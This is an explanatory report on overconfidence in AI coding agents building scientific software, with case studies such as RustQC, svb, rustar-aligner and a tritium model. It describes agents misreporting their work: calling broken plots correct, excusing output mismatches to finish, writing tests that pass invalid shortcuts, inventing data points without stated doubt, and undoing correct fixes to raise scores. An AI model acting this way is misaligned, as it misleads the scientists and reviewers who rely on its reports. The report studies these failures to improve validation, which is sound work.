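# Overconfidence of AI coding agents in their own scientifically incorrect work

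## Confidence and correctness in scientific code

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise software with little step-by-step supervision. Scientists now use them to build research programs, port old ones to new languages and speed up slow ones. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (28 July 2026), a post introducing a field report on eight such projects, OpenAI wrote that agents "often expressed confidence even when their work contained clear errors". The report's contributors wrote up their projects afterward and give no rate, so the finding is no more precise than "often". OpenAI sells Codex, one of the agents used, so the admission runs against its commercial interest and is somewhat easier to believe.

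Most people who depend on research software never read its code. A biologist studying gene activity runs an aligner (a program that matches fragments of sequenced RNA to their places in a genome), feeds the resulting counts into a statistical test and publishes the results. If the aligner drops some fragments or shifts a quality score, nothing in her ordinary work will reveal the error. She relies on whoever decided that the program was finished. If an agent wrote the program and its maintainer accepted the agent's claim that it was finished without checking, she is relying on that claim too.

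### How an agent reports on its own work

In this report, a coding agent is a large language model with tools that reads, writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal. The model generates text and code from the text it receives. A second program, the harness, lets the model open files and run commands, and adds the printed output to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the model writes a final message or the budget runs out.

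A coding agent's final message usually contains a verdict on its work, such as that the port is complete, all tests pass, or the output matches. Here, "self-assessment" means any verdict an agent gives on its own work, whether stated or implied. Submitting a finished patch, for example, implies that the patch works. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a finished patch on every run of a set of ordinary bug-fixing tasks but fixed the bug in 44% of them.

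A user can also ask an agent to state its confidence as a number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability that another agent, built on the same model, would succeed or had succeeded at a software task. In their opening example, the estimate was 72% before any code was written and 92% after there was a patch to review, but the patch failed.

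Overconfidence is confidence, stated or implied, that exceeds the rate at which the work is in fact correct.

### Three failures under one name

People use "overconfidence" to mean at least three different things, and the remedies differ. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), the field report behind OpenAI's post, contains a clear example of each.

Sometimes the agent does not notice its error. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute used an agent to extend kuva, a library for drawing scientific plots. The agent would assert that a plot looked correct when its labels overlapped, an axis was wrong or an element was upside down. Ferguson responded by having every test draw a plot, more than 900 so far, and looking at each one himself. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing physics papers, reports that an agent's electrodynamics scripts ran to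 completion but produced zero output, and that agents typically accepted this kind of result as valid. Asking an agent to be more honest would probably do little about such errors, because the agent is unaware of them.

An agent may also find a deviation and excuse it. Philip Ewels of the company Seqera had an agent combine fifteen quality-control tools for RNA sequencing into one program, RustQC, whose numbers had to match those of the originals. The failures were almost all small differences in numbers and formatting rather than crashes. According to Ewels, the agent was nearly always aware of these differences, but it departed from its instructions in order to finish and declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". This is sometimes true, because rounding can make two correct programs disagree in the last digits. But whether a given difference matters is a scientific decision,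 and an agent trying to complete a task is badly placed to make it. The scientist can make that decision instead by setting a tolerance before the run.

The remaining failure is to claim a check that was never adequate. While building svb, a library that compresses raw signal data from DNA sequencers, Ferguson's agent repeatedly tried simplified methods that were incorrect, and wrote tests for them that "passed", looked plausible and were not valid. Here the agent's confidence has a reason behind it, only a bad one. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for this systematically in finite element analysis, the standard way of computing how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. They took 249 runs in which an agent had submitted wrong code and traced what the agent had checked beforehand. In 73.1% of the runs the tests covered too little of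 the task. In 70.3% the agent leaned on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code, so that the two agreed with each other and were both wrong. (A run could fall into several categories. Language models did the labelling, from a codebook that the researchers had built by hand, so the decimals deserve less trust than the order of magnitude.)

The cases overlap, since an agent may fail to notice a fault because its test was inadequate. A reviewer can distinguish them by whether the run's log contains no trace of the fault, a trace that the agent explained away, or a check that could never have exposed it.

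### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated probabilities can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed success rates. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80%. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates correct work from incorrect work, regardless of the average level of confidence.

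In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each attempt ten tasks and succeed on four. Agent A estimates an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B estimates 90% on the four tasks that succeed and 70% on the six that fail, an average of 78%. Kaddour and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average estimate minus the true success rate, so A is overconfident by 40 percentage points and B by 38.

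| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 80% | 78% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 38 points |
| Expected calibration error | 40 points | 46 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A and B are almost equally overconfident. B does worse on expected calibration error, which groups the tasks by stated probability and averages the size of the gap between stated probability and actual success rate in each group, because its stated probabilities are 10 points too low on its successes and 70 points too high on its failures. Yet B is far more useful. A reviewer who reads only the work that B scores below 80% reads six pieces and catches all six failures. A's scores don't help her decide where to start.

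The last row of the table shows this as the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Average overconfidence is easy to correct given enough past results. Subtracting 40 points from each of A's estimates would make A perfectly calibrated, with 40% stated and 40% achieved. But the estimates would still be identical, so they wouldn't help someone decide what to review. That requires discrimination, the ability to give correct work higher estimates than incorrect work, which is harder to obtain. An agent can have it and still be very overconfident. Real agents may well lack both calibration and discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues found large overconfidence on ordinary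 software tasks, with some agents predicting 77% success and achieving 22%.

### Why scientific code is hard to check

All of these measures take for granted that somebody knows which tasks succeeded. In research that is often the hard part.

Unit tests, which are small automatic checks that compare a piece of code with a known result, are difficult to write for scientific code because researchers mostly run programs to find answers nobody knows yet. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, suggests writing the calculation a second time in a form that is very slow but obviously correct, then comparing the fast version with it. This catches mistakes introduced while making the code faster, but not a misunderstanding that went into both versions.

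A silent error is a fault that lets a program run but produces plausible, wrong results. It can be tiny. In one of the ports that Li and colleagues describe, the agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where the original program had "greater than". The two conditions differ only when the two values are exactly equal, so the fault did not always show and was nearly invisible in the output.

Agents also tend to write code that produces silent errors. Good commercial software tends to be "defensive". A web server, for example, should stay up when it receives bad input, so it fills in a default and continues. A data analysis should instead stop as soon as something unexpected happens. The Fred Hutch guide observes that Anthropic's Claude writes code in the commercial style because that style counts as good in most settings. Its author therefore keeps a standing instruction against silent fallbacks,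 such as a program loading the first statistical model available when it cannot find the one it needs. Such a program finishes without an error message and reports the results of the wrong model.

Hamdi and colleagues point out that a checker of finite element code has to distinguish acceptable numerical discrepancies from implementation mistakes across all the shapes, loads and materials that the task covers. The checker will miss faults if its tolerance is too loose and flag rounding differences if it is too tight.

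Software can be free of bugs and still be scientifically wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that implemented a model of tritium (radioactive hydrogen) trapped in a material's defects. Heating the material, or annealing it, heals these defects and releases the tritium, so the equation needs a term for that process. The scientific paper used as the reference omitted this term, and so did the agent. As a result, the program overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond correctly to annealing. Comparing the code with the reference paper would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed, so finding it required knowledge of the physics.

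*SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to scientific software, sorts agents' failures by cause. It lists 77 errors for the model Kimi K3 across 119 tasks. More than half concerned the science: 20 came from a wrong or incomplete scientific concept or mathematical definition, and 21 from a repair that handled the case at hand but did not apply the same scientific principle to other conditions. The other 36 were mistakes that could occur in any software, either patching the symptom or fixing one part of the system and leaving the rest inconsistent with it.

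Better models do not obviously make the reviewer's job easier. *SWE-bench Science* counts fewer errors for Claude Opus 5, 58 in all. But *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), which tested models on writing solvers for quantum computing, found that weaker models mostly failed to produce code that ran. It concludes that as models improve, the bottleneck moves from writing code that runs to writing code that is scientifically correct. If the pattern holds more widely, stronger models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be silent, with no crash to warn the reviewer.

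### Errors that people made

This also happens with code written by people. In 2014 the chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a procedure for working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, with Python scripts to process the files. NMR gives a characteristic number, the chemical shift, for each atom it detects. A chemist computes the shifts expected for each candidate structure and looks for the candidate that fits the measurement. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the scripts combined the shifts of the different shapes using the energy of each. The energies were in one set of files and the shifts in another.

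In 2019, Neupane, Neupane and colleagues at the University of Hawai'i used the scripts on compounds from a cyanobacterium and got different shifts on different computers. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the values for one calculation: the correct 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, 172.7 on macOS Mojave, and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. The scripts got a list of files from the operating system and relied on both sets of files being in the same order. On some systems they were not, so the scripts paired the energy of one shape with the shifts of another. The error was silent because the scripts did not crash and the result was believable.

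It is unclear how much damage the bug did. Chemistry World reported that the 2014 paper had been cited more than 150 times, but that probably not every citing study had used the code. The Hawai'i values were off by less than one part per million, though a worse mismatch of shapes could produce a larger error. Readers can't easily tell which results to distrust because, as ChemistryViews noted, papers seldom state the operating system. The scripts had been public for five years when somebody ran the same calculation on a second kind of machine and saw the difference.

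Li and colleagues cite other cases, including an error in the radiation code of a NASA climate model of Mars and data-analysis errors that invalidated published findings on the microbes in tumours. They also cite a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts, 74% of which failed on the first run in a clean environment, though those failures were at least easy to notice. An agent's code is thus an alternative to code written by people who were often short of time and engineering training, and who also believed that their programs worked.

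There are three views on how humans should review the work of overconfident agents. The first is that reviewers should accept the work only on the evidence of outside tests and ignore the agent's own verdict. The second is that tests are not enough and experts must also read the code. The third is that other agents should do much of the checking. These views differ on how large the overconfidence is, whether reviewers can use an agent's stated confidence to decide where to look, what they can conclude about the science from passing tests, and how many errors human reviewers catch.

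## The case for trusting outside tests and never the agent's word

The field report by Li and colleagues offers the best support for the view that reviewers should accept an agent's work only on the evidence of outside tests. A test is "outside" here if its standard of correctness comes from somewhere other than the agent, such as the output of an older program, the known answer to a simulated problem, or a limit that a scientist set before the run. The agent may still write the comparison scripts, as long as it doesn't decide what the right answer is.

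A reviewer who reads "the port is complete" can't tell whether the agent missed an error, excused one or ran a worthless check. Comparing the port's output with an independent standard can expose a wrong number in any of these cases. A reviewer who can't read the code can still use this comparison, and the agent can use the mismatches to correct its work.

### Eight projects, written up afterwards

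Li and colleagues asked eight groups to write accounts of projects they had already carried out, covering the problem, the part that people played, the evidence they required before accepting the result, and what went wrong. Li and colleagues put the accounts into a common format, checked them for internal consistency and looked at some of the public code. They did not rerun every benchmark or confirm every result, and the groups had followed no common protocol. A figure such as RustQC's sixty-fold speed-up is therefore the developer's own measurement of his program.

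Li and colleagues are more cautious about self-assessment in the report than OpenAI is in its post. They write that agents' self-assessments "did not provide reliable evidence of completion". In seven of the eight projects, people judged when the work was finished. The team behind HelixForge, a tool for making test genomes, had a rule that they never relied solely on an agent's report that a component was complete or that its tests had passed. The rule doesn't prove that trusting the agent would have gone wrong, but some of the accounts include evidence that it could. In bayesm, a statistics package, agents added new methods that gave plausible results but were defective.

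OpenAI's post makes the stronger claim that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The evidence for "often" comes mainly from two developers, the only contributors who describe at any length agents being confident in work that was wrong. Ewels calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". Ferguson reports confident errors for kuva and, in a different form, for svb. The accounts of cyvcf2 (a library for reading files of genetic variants), hifiasm (a genome assembler) and HI.SIM (a simulator of DNA sequencing) contain no example.

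Ewels and Ferguson both seem to have worked mostly with Anthropic's models. According to OpenAI's post, five of the eight groups used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But Ferguson writes that he used Claude Code throughout. According to Seqera's *AI & Provenance*, a statement in RustQC's documentation, agents, chiefly Claude and Seqera's own assistant, wrote nearly all of the program's code. OpenAI therefore had less to lose than it seems by remarking that agents are overconfident, since the clearest evidence concerns a competitor's product. This doesn't weaken the evidence, because Ewels and Ferguson work for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and both are enthusiastic about what agents let them build.

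### RustQC and the comparison of outputs

In *Introducing RustQC*, Ewels (2026) describes asking Claude Code to rewrite dupRadar, a quality-control program, in Rust, a programming language he had never written. He left it running over lunch. By the end of the weekend he had a working version of RustQC that covered all fifteen tools in the quality-control stage of nf-core/rnaseq, a pipeline that thousands of research groups use to process RNA sequencing data. Getting its output to match that of the original tools took another month.

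During that month Ewels repeated the same cycle many times. He described what a tool should do, the agent wrote the code, the pipeline ran, and a comparison listed the mismatches. The agent tended to excuse the mismatches, and Ewels had to argue that they mattered before it fixed them.

His test harness (the data, scripts and comparisons that check a program's output automatically) at first compared one tool at a time on small inputs. Later he ran the whole nf-core/rnaseq pipeline twice, once with the original tools and once with RustQC, and compared all the outputs. Nextflow, the software that runs the pipeline, repeats the same steps in the same way each time. Its companion nf-test stores a snapshot of each expected file and flags any change in a value, column, header or file name, so the agent could not pass the test by arguing that a difference was acceptable.

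Ewels used real sequencing data because its errors and quality patterns are hard to imitate. He needed a lot of it because many unusual cases appeared only at realistic scale. The main benchmark had about 186 million reads, which are short stretches of sequence from the machine. The original tools took 15 hours and 34 minutes to process it one after another, and RustQC took just under 15 minutes.

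Ewels did not review the code line by line. He didn't know the language, so reading it would have told him little, and he argues that he didn't need to understand the code as long as its output matched. This argument is the most persuasive part of the case for outside tests, because comparing outputs let him apply his expertise in the tools to code he couldn't have written. He had written the first version of the pipeline in 2016 and knew what its outputs should look like.

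The test harness was less independent of the agents than this account suggests. According to Seqera's statement, Claude wrote tests, and Seqera's assistant wrote the benchmarking pipeline, ran the benchmarks and analysed the results. Two things remained outside the agents' control: the original R and Python tools generated the reference files, and Ewels decided that a mismatch counted as a failure. That was apparently enough, but a bug in an agent-written comparison script could have hidden a real difference, so somebody has to guard against such bugs separately.

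The validation has other gaps. Ewels writes in the field report that he tested on public data from several organisms, but Seqera states that the focus was human data and that nobody has formally validated RustQC on other organisms or on sequencing machines from makers other than Illumina. Perhaps he tested the other organisms informally. RustQC also covers only the features that the pipeline uses, and it matches particular versions of the original tools, so an update to any of them could mean that the outputs no longer match. Ewels describes the output as "near-identical", "functionally identical" and "identical". The tool-by-tool comparison tables in the documentation are more useful than these descriptions for deciding whether to adopt the program.

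In *rewrites.bio*, Ewels (2026) turned the experience into principles for rewriting scientific software with AI. The central one is that a rewrite should reproduce the original's output exactly. People trust an established tool because it has been used and corrected for years, and that trust doesn't carry over to a rewrite that gives different results. Even an otherwise harmless change in rounding causes problems when researchers pool datasets processed with different versions. So any improvement that changes the output should be off by default and clearly documented for users who want to turn it on.

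Several of the other principles follow from distrust of the agent's judgement. Developers should work in small steps and compare outputs after each one. They should benchmark on real data and publish the commands, name the exact version of the original they compared against, and make unsupported features stop with an error that points to the original tool. They should also disclose that an AI wrote the code and explain how they checked it. If the agent claims to have found a bug in the original, the developer should reproduce it by hand on clean data before reporting it, and should never offer an AI-generated test case as evidence. The remaining principles concern credit and upkeep. Developers should cite the original authors, keep the source open where possible, and recheck the rewrite whenever the original changes.

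### Plots that only a person can judge

kuva, Ferguson's plotting library, has no original to match. He designed it and wrote the first 11 plot types by hand, then had agents extend it to more than 60. Automatic tests cover the numbers and the structure of each plot, but a plot can pass them and still be unreadable. The agent called such plots correct, and Ferguson found the faults by looking.

The outside test in this case is Ferguson's own visual check, and he has to look at more than 900 images before a release, so trusting only outside tests doesn't always save labour. He bases his conclusion that no model can yet judge whether a plot is readable on work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and it might not hold for a model that interprets images better.

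### Stuck at 90% parity

The aligner STAR consists of more than 20,000 lines of C and C++. Many laboratories depend on it, but its active development seems to have stopped, so Ferguson and others set out to reproduce it in Rust as rustar-aligner. They measured progress by parity, the share of outputs on which a rewrite agrees with its reference implementation, the existing program used as the standard.

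The agents got stuck at about 90% parity. Several bugs offset one another, so fixing any one of them lowered parity. As an invented example, suppose one bug makes certain scores a point too high and another sets the cut-off a point too high, so the two cancel out. An agent that fixes only the scores sees more reads disagree with STAR, takes the fix for a mistake and undoes it. Ferguson's agents kept reverting in this way. Each reversal implied that the older version was better, and the overall parity score seemed to confirm it.

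The team got past this problem by comparing the programs in finer detail. They let the agent edit STAR as well, adding messages showing what it was doing at each stage, and then followed single reads through both programs until the two diverged. Each divergence led to a particular bug, regardless of how the total changed. The team also told the agent to keep going when a correct change temporarily lowered the score.

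Tracing also helped when the agent relied on code that never ran. Some sections of STAR's source are active only for long reads, and the agent kept basing decisions on them even though the data consisted of short reads. Editing those sections changed nothing in the trace, so the agent had to look elsewhere. Some faults were still hard to see, including the stray "greater than or equal to" mentioned earlier.

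The team reports final agreement of 99.815% for single-end reads and 99.883% for paired-end reads, where the machine reads a fragment from both ends. These percentages come from a test on 10,000 yeast reads and exclude ties. The *STAR compatibility* page from scverse, the open-source consortium that now maintains the program, reports 96.5% raw agreement on position for single-end reads. Of the 313 disagreements, 299 were ties, where the read fitted several places in the genome equally well and both programs found the same places but picked different ones as the main result. The programs use different random number generators, so even the same seed leads to different picks. With ties excluded, 8,611 of 8,627 single-end reads match.

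Leaving out ties is reasonable, but RustQC's agent kept making the same kind of decision when it called a difference acceptable. The rustar-aligner developers can defend their decision because they verified that the 299 cases were real ties and published the raw figure next to the adjusted one. Readers can easily miss the exclusion, because neither the summary table in the field report nor *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, The Decoder's news article about the report, mentions ties.

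The published figures also contain small mistakes. The paired-end counts on scverse's page, 16,284 matches out of 16,306, come to 99.865%, which the same page lists for an earlier stage of the project. The field report gives 10,862 as the number of entries in STAR's suffix array, the sorted index that it searches, but scverse's page gives it as the number of entries that used to differ. scverse's page must be right, because an index of the yeast genome's roughly 12 million bases would have millions of entries. Neither mistake matters much for the result, but they suggest that nobody outside the project has checked the numbers.

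A more serious limit is that parity covers only the five fields the team compared: where a read maps, how it lines up there, the confidence score for that position, how many places the read fits, and whether the two ends of a pair belong together. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, they found faults that these fields could not have shown. The program counted unmapped reads in the wrong categories. It added 33 to the quality scores in its output files, which doubled the average quality that later tools reported. It also dropped some fields that Salmon, a program for estimating gene activity, relies on, and Salmon's estimates got worse.

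A sample of 10,000 reads also can't reveal much about rare errors. A fault that affects one read in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. In a dataset as large as the one Ewels used, it would affect around 3,700 reads.

### When the test is wrong

HelixForge puts known mutations into real sequencing data so that developers can test mutation-finding programs against a known answer. The company MinosAI built it in about a month with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex to replace a slower tool, BamSurgeon. The team ran both tools with the same data, mutations and random seeds, and called this comparison the most useful thing they made.

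One of their audits checked strand balance. Sequencing reads should come from DNA's two strands in similar numbers, so a lopsided count near an inserted mutation suggests that the tool has left a trace. The audit reported an imbalance, but it was an artifact of checking only a sample of the reads. The agents responded by changing the GPU code, which had been correct.

This is almost the reverse of overconfidence, because the agents took the test to be right and their own code to be wrong. A harness that rewards passing tests encourages them to do so. An agent can then damage a correct program while every message it writes is modest and cooperative. This complicates the view that only outside tests deserve trust, since that rule works only when the tests are right. Li and colleagues conclude that people must review the test harness as carefully as the code, especially because agents often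 help to write it.

Elsewhere in HelixForge, the missing tests mattered more than the faulty one. Early versions mishandled overlapping insertions and deletions, producing genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. The team then made the program stop with an error whenever it could not make an edit safely. Trained geneticists also looked at intermediate results and recognised some as artificial, although the files were technically valid. The team turned several of these observations into further automatic audits.

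HelixForge was 59.6 times as fast as BamSurgeon from start to finish, and its average error in mutation frequency was 0.034, compared with 0.076 for BamSurgeon. But the comparison covers only one donor and one ten-million-base stretch of a single chromosome. MinosAI has not published the source code, so other researchers can test the output through its hosted service but can't inspect the code to find the cause of odd results.

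### How the burden of checking grows

Li and colleagues found that validation took more work the more software a project affected and the more it changed scientific behaviour. The table describes five of the projects in these terms.

| Project | What the agents changed | What counted as correct | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Small edits inside an existing program | Byte-identical output | Wrote the opening prompt |
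| hifiasm | Faster routines inside an existing program | Reads in the same order as before | Designed the prompt, datasets and metric |
| rustar-aligner | Complete rewrite in another language | Agreement with STAR on five fields, apart from ties | Chose the architecture and the testing method |
| RustQC | Fifteen tools merged into one | Output matching the originals | Directed the comparisons for about a month |
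| HelixForge | New design for graphics processors | Accuracy on known mutations, and realism | Set the order of work and reviewed each stage |

HI.SIM is at the low end. It generates artificial sequencing reads with realistic errors, and Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to make it faster. The model cut repeated calculations, unnecessary copying and small writes to disk, which reduced the running time by 23.72%. A second pass with GPT-5.6 cut the remaining time by 9.5%, for a total reduction of 30.97%. There was essentially no human intervention after the prompt, and the output was byte-for-byte identical to the original's.

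Byte identity is the strictest possible acceptance criterion (a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that the work must meet to count as correct). It involves no tolerance, no ties and no list of fields to compare, so it leaves no room for the excuses that took Ewels a month to deal with. Anyone who doubts the result can run both programs and compare the files. HI.SIM still departs from the strict version of the view, because the agent built the test workloads as well as the code. All four workloads used the same simulated error pattern. Output could conceivably differ on other kinds of input, though this is less likely with small local edits than with a rewrite.

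hifiasm shows how quickly judgement returns once identical output is no longer the target. The program assembles genomes from long reads and has about 178,000 lines of code. Suyash Shringarpure, also of OpenAI, considered byte identity too strict for an optimisation and a full assessment of assembly quality too complex. He settled on a substitute: the optimised program had to put reads in the same order as the original did, with no deviation beyond rounding.

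GPT-5.5's first proposals included doing fewer rounds of error correction and fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. Shringarpure addressed these with more detailed instructions and measured the surviving candidates on a separate dataset that the agent had not worked with. The best one reduced the running time by 25.1% on that dataset and by 14.7% on real human reads. On the human data, the number of overlaps between reads differed from the original's by 43 out of 10.77 million. Shringarpure interprets this as a sign that the two assemblies were almost identical. He is probably right, but this is a scientist's judgment about a discrepancy, and he did not have to make one for HI.SIM.

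The amount of code matters less than the gradient implies when every part has a reference to compare with. The agents that rewrote the whole bayesm package needed fewer than five hours of an engineer's guidance because each function had an original to check against. The defects were in the extensions, where the reference was incomplete or missing. A reviewer planning her time should therefore look at how much of the new behaviour has an independent reference before looking at how many lines have changed.

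### Selected cases, older models and an interested publisher

Li and colleagues describe their sample as narrow and selected, and it could be biased in either direction. Groups whose projects collapsed had little to submit, so the cases may make agents and the methods used to check them look better than they are. A project whose tests missed a serious fault would also count as a success until somebody noticed. But the cases could instead make agents look worse, because developers remember the times an agent was confidently wrong better than the many times it correctly reported that it was done, and nobody counted either.

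The apparent agreement among the groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues asked every contributor what evidence the result had needed and what had gone wrong, and those questions encourage answers about validation. The cases do show how the agent's word can fail, and each gives enough detail to see why a comparison exposed the fault and the agent's message did not.

One fair objection is that this evidence comes from older models. Ferguson used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Ho began with GPT-5.2, and newer models have replaced all of these. Models have improved a lot between versions. Ewels tried similar rewrites in 2025 and failed, and he credits better models and better agent software for the success of RustQC a few months later. Agents may have become better at assessing their own work too.

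The case for outside tests would hold even if agents became much more reliable. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time when it reports success. One in twenty of those programs is still wrong, and the agent's message doesn't identify which. Comparing their output with a reference can, where one exists. It is harder to decide when the comparison is worth the time. A month of comparisons is well worth it for a pipeline that thousands of groups use, but much less obviously so for a script that one student will run twice.

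OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion that agents are very productive, provided that people build good tests, because it sells agents. The report even estimates how much money agent-assisted maintenance could save. OpenAI employees wrote or co-wrote three of the eight accounts (HI.SIM, hifiasm and bayesm). Those three describe some of the most hands-off work, while the sharpest complaints about overconfidence come from outsiders who mainly used Claude. This pattern could have arisen without anyone slanting their account, because HI.SIM and hifiasm were also among the easier projects to check. But the employer, the model and the difficulty of the task all vary together, so the report can't support a comparison of Codex with Claude or the conclusion that OpenAI's agents need less supervision.

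The strongest evidence against this view comes from svb, where the agent's tests passed on incorrect methods and Ferguson caught them by reading the code. Those weren't outside tests, because the agent wrote them, but a reviewer who sees only that the tests passed may not know who wrote them or what they leave out.

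## The case for experts reading the code as well

svb looks like an ideal candidate for outside tests. Existing programs have to be able to read the data it compresses, so there is a working standard to compare it with. Yet Ferguson, in OpenAI's field report, describes having to read the code at each iteration to catch the agent's faults. On this view, somebody who knows the science has to inspect the source even when the output looks right.

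### Where svb's tests fell short

A nanopore DNA sequencer records an electrical signal as a long series of integers, and svb compresses the series in three steps. Delta encoding replaces each number with its difference from the previous one, which is usually small. Zigzag encoding turns negative differences into positive numbers, so that 0, −1, 1 and −2 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. StreamVByte then stores each number in as few bytes as it needs. These steps can't be approximated, because any program that opens the file has to reverse them exactly.

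The agent kept approximating anyway, and Ferguson had to steer it back to the specification. He gives no example of the invalid tests the agent wrote for its shortcuts, but a hypothetical one could compress some numbers, decompress them with the same library and check that the original numbers come back. A library that didn't compress anything would pass this test, and so would one that used a format no other program could read.

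svb also has better tests, automatic checks that pass data between it and streamvbyte64, the most widely used Rust library of this kind. These checks would fail if svb used a private format. Ferguson doesn't explain why reading the code found the faults first. The checks may have come later or missed those cases, or he may have read the code before running them. svb is therefore strong evidence against trusting tests that an agent wrote, but weaker evidence against trusting independent ones.

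Most of the faults were in the standard steps, for which a reference existed, while the agent handled Ferguson's new decoding methods well once he had specified them. A reviewer who read only the code that had no reference would have missed most of the faults.

### Faults that no test has triggered

Comparing outputs checks only the inputs that somebody ran. The source code determines the result for every input, so a person reading it can notice a fault that no test has triggered.

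As an invented example, suppose svb's delta step used "saturating" subtraction, which limits results to the range of a signed 16-bit number. Many processors offer this operation alongside the correct one. The two give the same result unless the signal jumps by more than about 32,767 between neighbouring values. If the signal fell from 20,000 to −20,000, the library would store the difference as −32,768 instead of −40,000 and later return −12,768 instead of −20,000. Ordinary recordings might never contain such a jump, so a comparison on millions of them could pass. Someone who knew the format could spot the problem from the name of the instruction.

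RustQC could still contain a rare fault of this kind, since Ewels checked only its outputs. Most users won't encounter an input too rare to appear among the 186 million test reads, but the risk matters more to a laboratory whose data differ from the test data.

Comparing outputs also can't correct a wrong claim about working code. The agent was certain that svb could not decode any faster. Delta decoding is slow because each value depends on the one before it. After many trials, Ferguson found that the processor could do the zigzag and StreamVByte work while it waited for those values. The combined version ran 1.52 times as fast as three separate passes. The slower version's output was already correct, so a comparison would not have prompted anyone to look for a faster one.

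*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes how a physicist supervised Claude Code through 57 sessions over 12 working days as it built CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program's nine outputs agree with those of an established program, CLASS-PT, to within about 1%. The physicist also judged whether the code produced its numbers "for the right reasons". The paper's central claim is that the way the physicist supervised the agent, rather than the model's ability, decided whether the software was trustworthy. That is hard to establish from one supervised project. But checking the reasons is useful even if the claim is wrong, because a tolerance of 1% leaves room for a wrong formula whose effect is small in the cases tested and larger elsewhere.

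### A missing term in a tritium model

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, by Chaitanya Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, gives a fuller account of what an expert can find. The laboratory develops TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through fusion reactor materials. TMAP8 complies with NQA-1, an American quality standard for the nuclear industry, so its developers already had strict rules for review. They used agents to add two validation cases, which compare the program's predictions with published experiments.

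For the first case, the developer gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a paper on tritium escaping from an irradiated ceramic as it heats up. The paper included a model that fitted the measurements, so the agent mainly had to translate it into TMAP8's terms. The agent left out the healing of defects, which the model represents with the term −*kC*, where *C* is the concentration of trapped tritium and *k* is the rate at which healing defects release it. Bhave and colleagues report that automated checks alone did not reveal the omission, and that finding it took extensive testing and adversarial human review, in which the reviewer tries to find fault with the work.

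They don't separate the contributions of the two. A reviewer may have noticed that the equation was missing a term, or someone may have seen that the simulated tritium barely responded to annealing and worked back from there. The latter would be a test of output, though only someone who knew the physics would think of it. They also describe the source paper inconsistently, as ambiguous in one place and as omitting the term in another. If it was only ambiguous, a more careful reading might have prevented the error.

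The agent later helped fit the model's parameters to the experiment, which cut the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Such fitting can hide a missing term because the other parameters shift to compensate. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an equation is complete, and reading the equation is a more direct check.

### Invented data points

The second case was harder. The developer asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to model an experiment in which deuterium (another form of hydrogen) escaped from tungsten through a thin layer of oxide. Nobody had published a model that reproduced the experiment, so the agent had to propose one. The developer and the agent tried different versions over about 70 commits, or saved sets of changes.

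To compare a model with the experiment, the developer asked the agent to read the measurements off the curves on a published graph. The agent captured some complicated trends, but it ignored some points, made up others, and expressed no doubt about its accuracy. A person eventually extracted the data by hand.

This error could have done more damage than an ordinary bug because the points were meant to be the standard for judging the model. If they had stayed in, the agent could have tuned the simulation to fit invented data, and every later comparison would have passed. The fault was in the data, so someone had to compare the points with the original graph to find it, and reading the simulation's source wouldn't have helped. The case therefore supports having experts inspect everything an agent supplies, more than having them read code in particular.

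### What written rules did and did not prevent

Both agents worked under AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions stored with the code. It set out how to write code, run tests, document changes and record the AI's part in them. Some of these instructions worked. For example, each agent asked for the relevant task number in the project's tracker before starting, as required. Bhave and colleagues also believe the file made plausible but wrong output less frequent by narrowing what the agents could do, though they don't report a comparison without it.

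The file did not prevent the missing term or the invented points. This is unsurprising, since a rule can require an agent to run the tests but can't supply physics that the rule's author hasn't thought of. The file also didn't stop the agents from overcomplicating their solutions. In the first case, the agent proposed writing a new C++ component when a simpler change to an input file was enough.

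During long sessions, the agents also failed to follow rules that were in the file, which Bhave and colleagues attribute to the limited amount of text a model can attend to at once. For rules that must always hold, they recommend pre-commit hooks, small scripts that run automatically before the version control system accepts a change. A hook can add the agent's session log to the project even if the agent doesn't.

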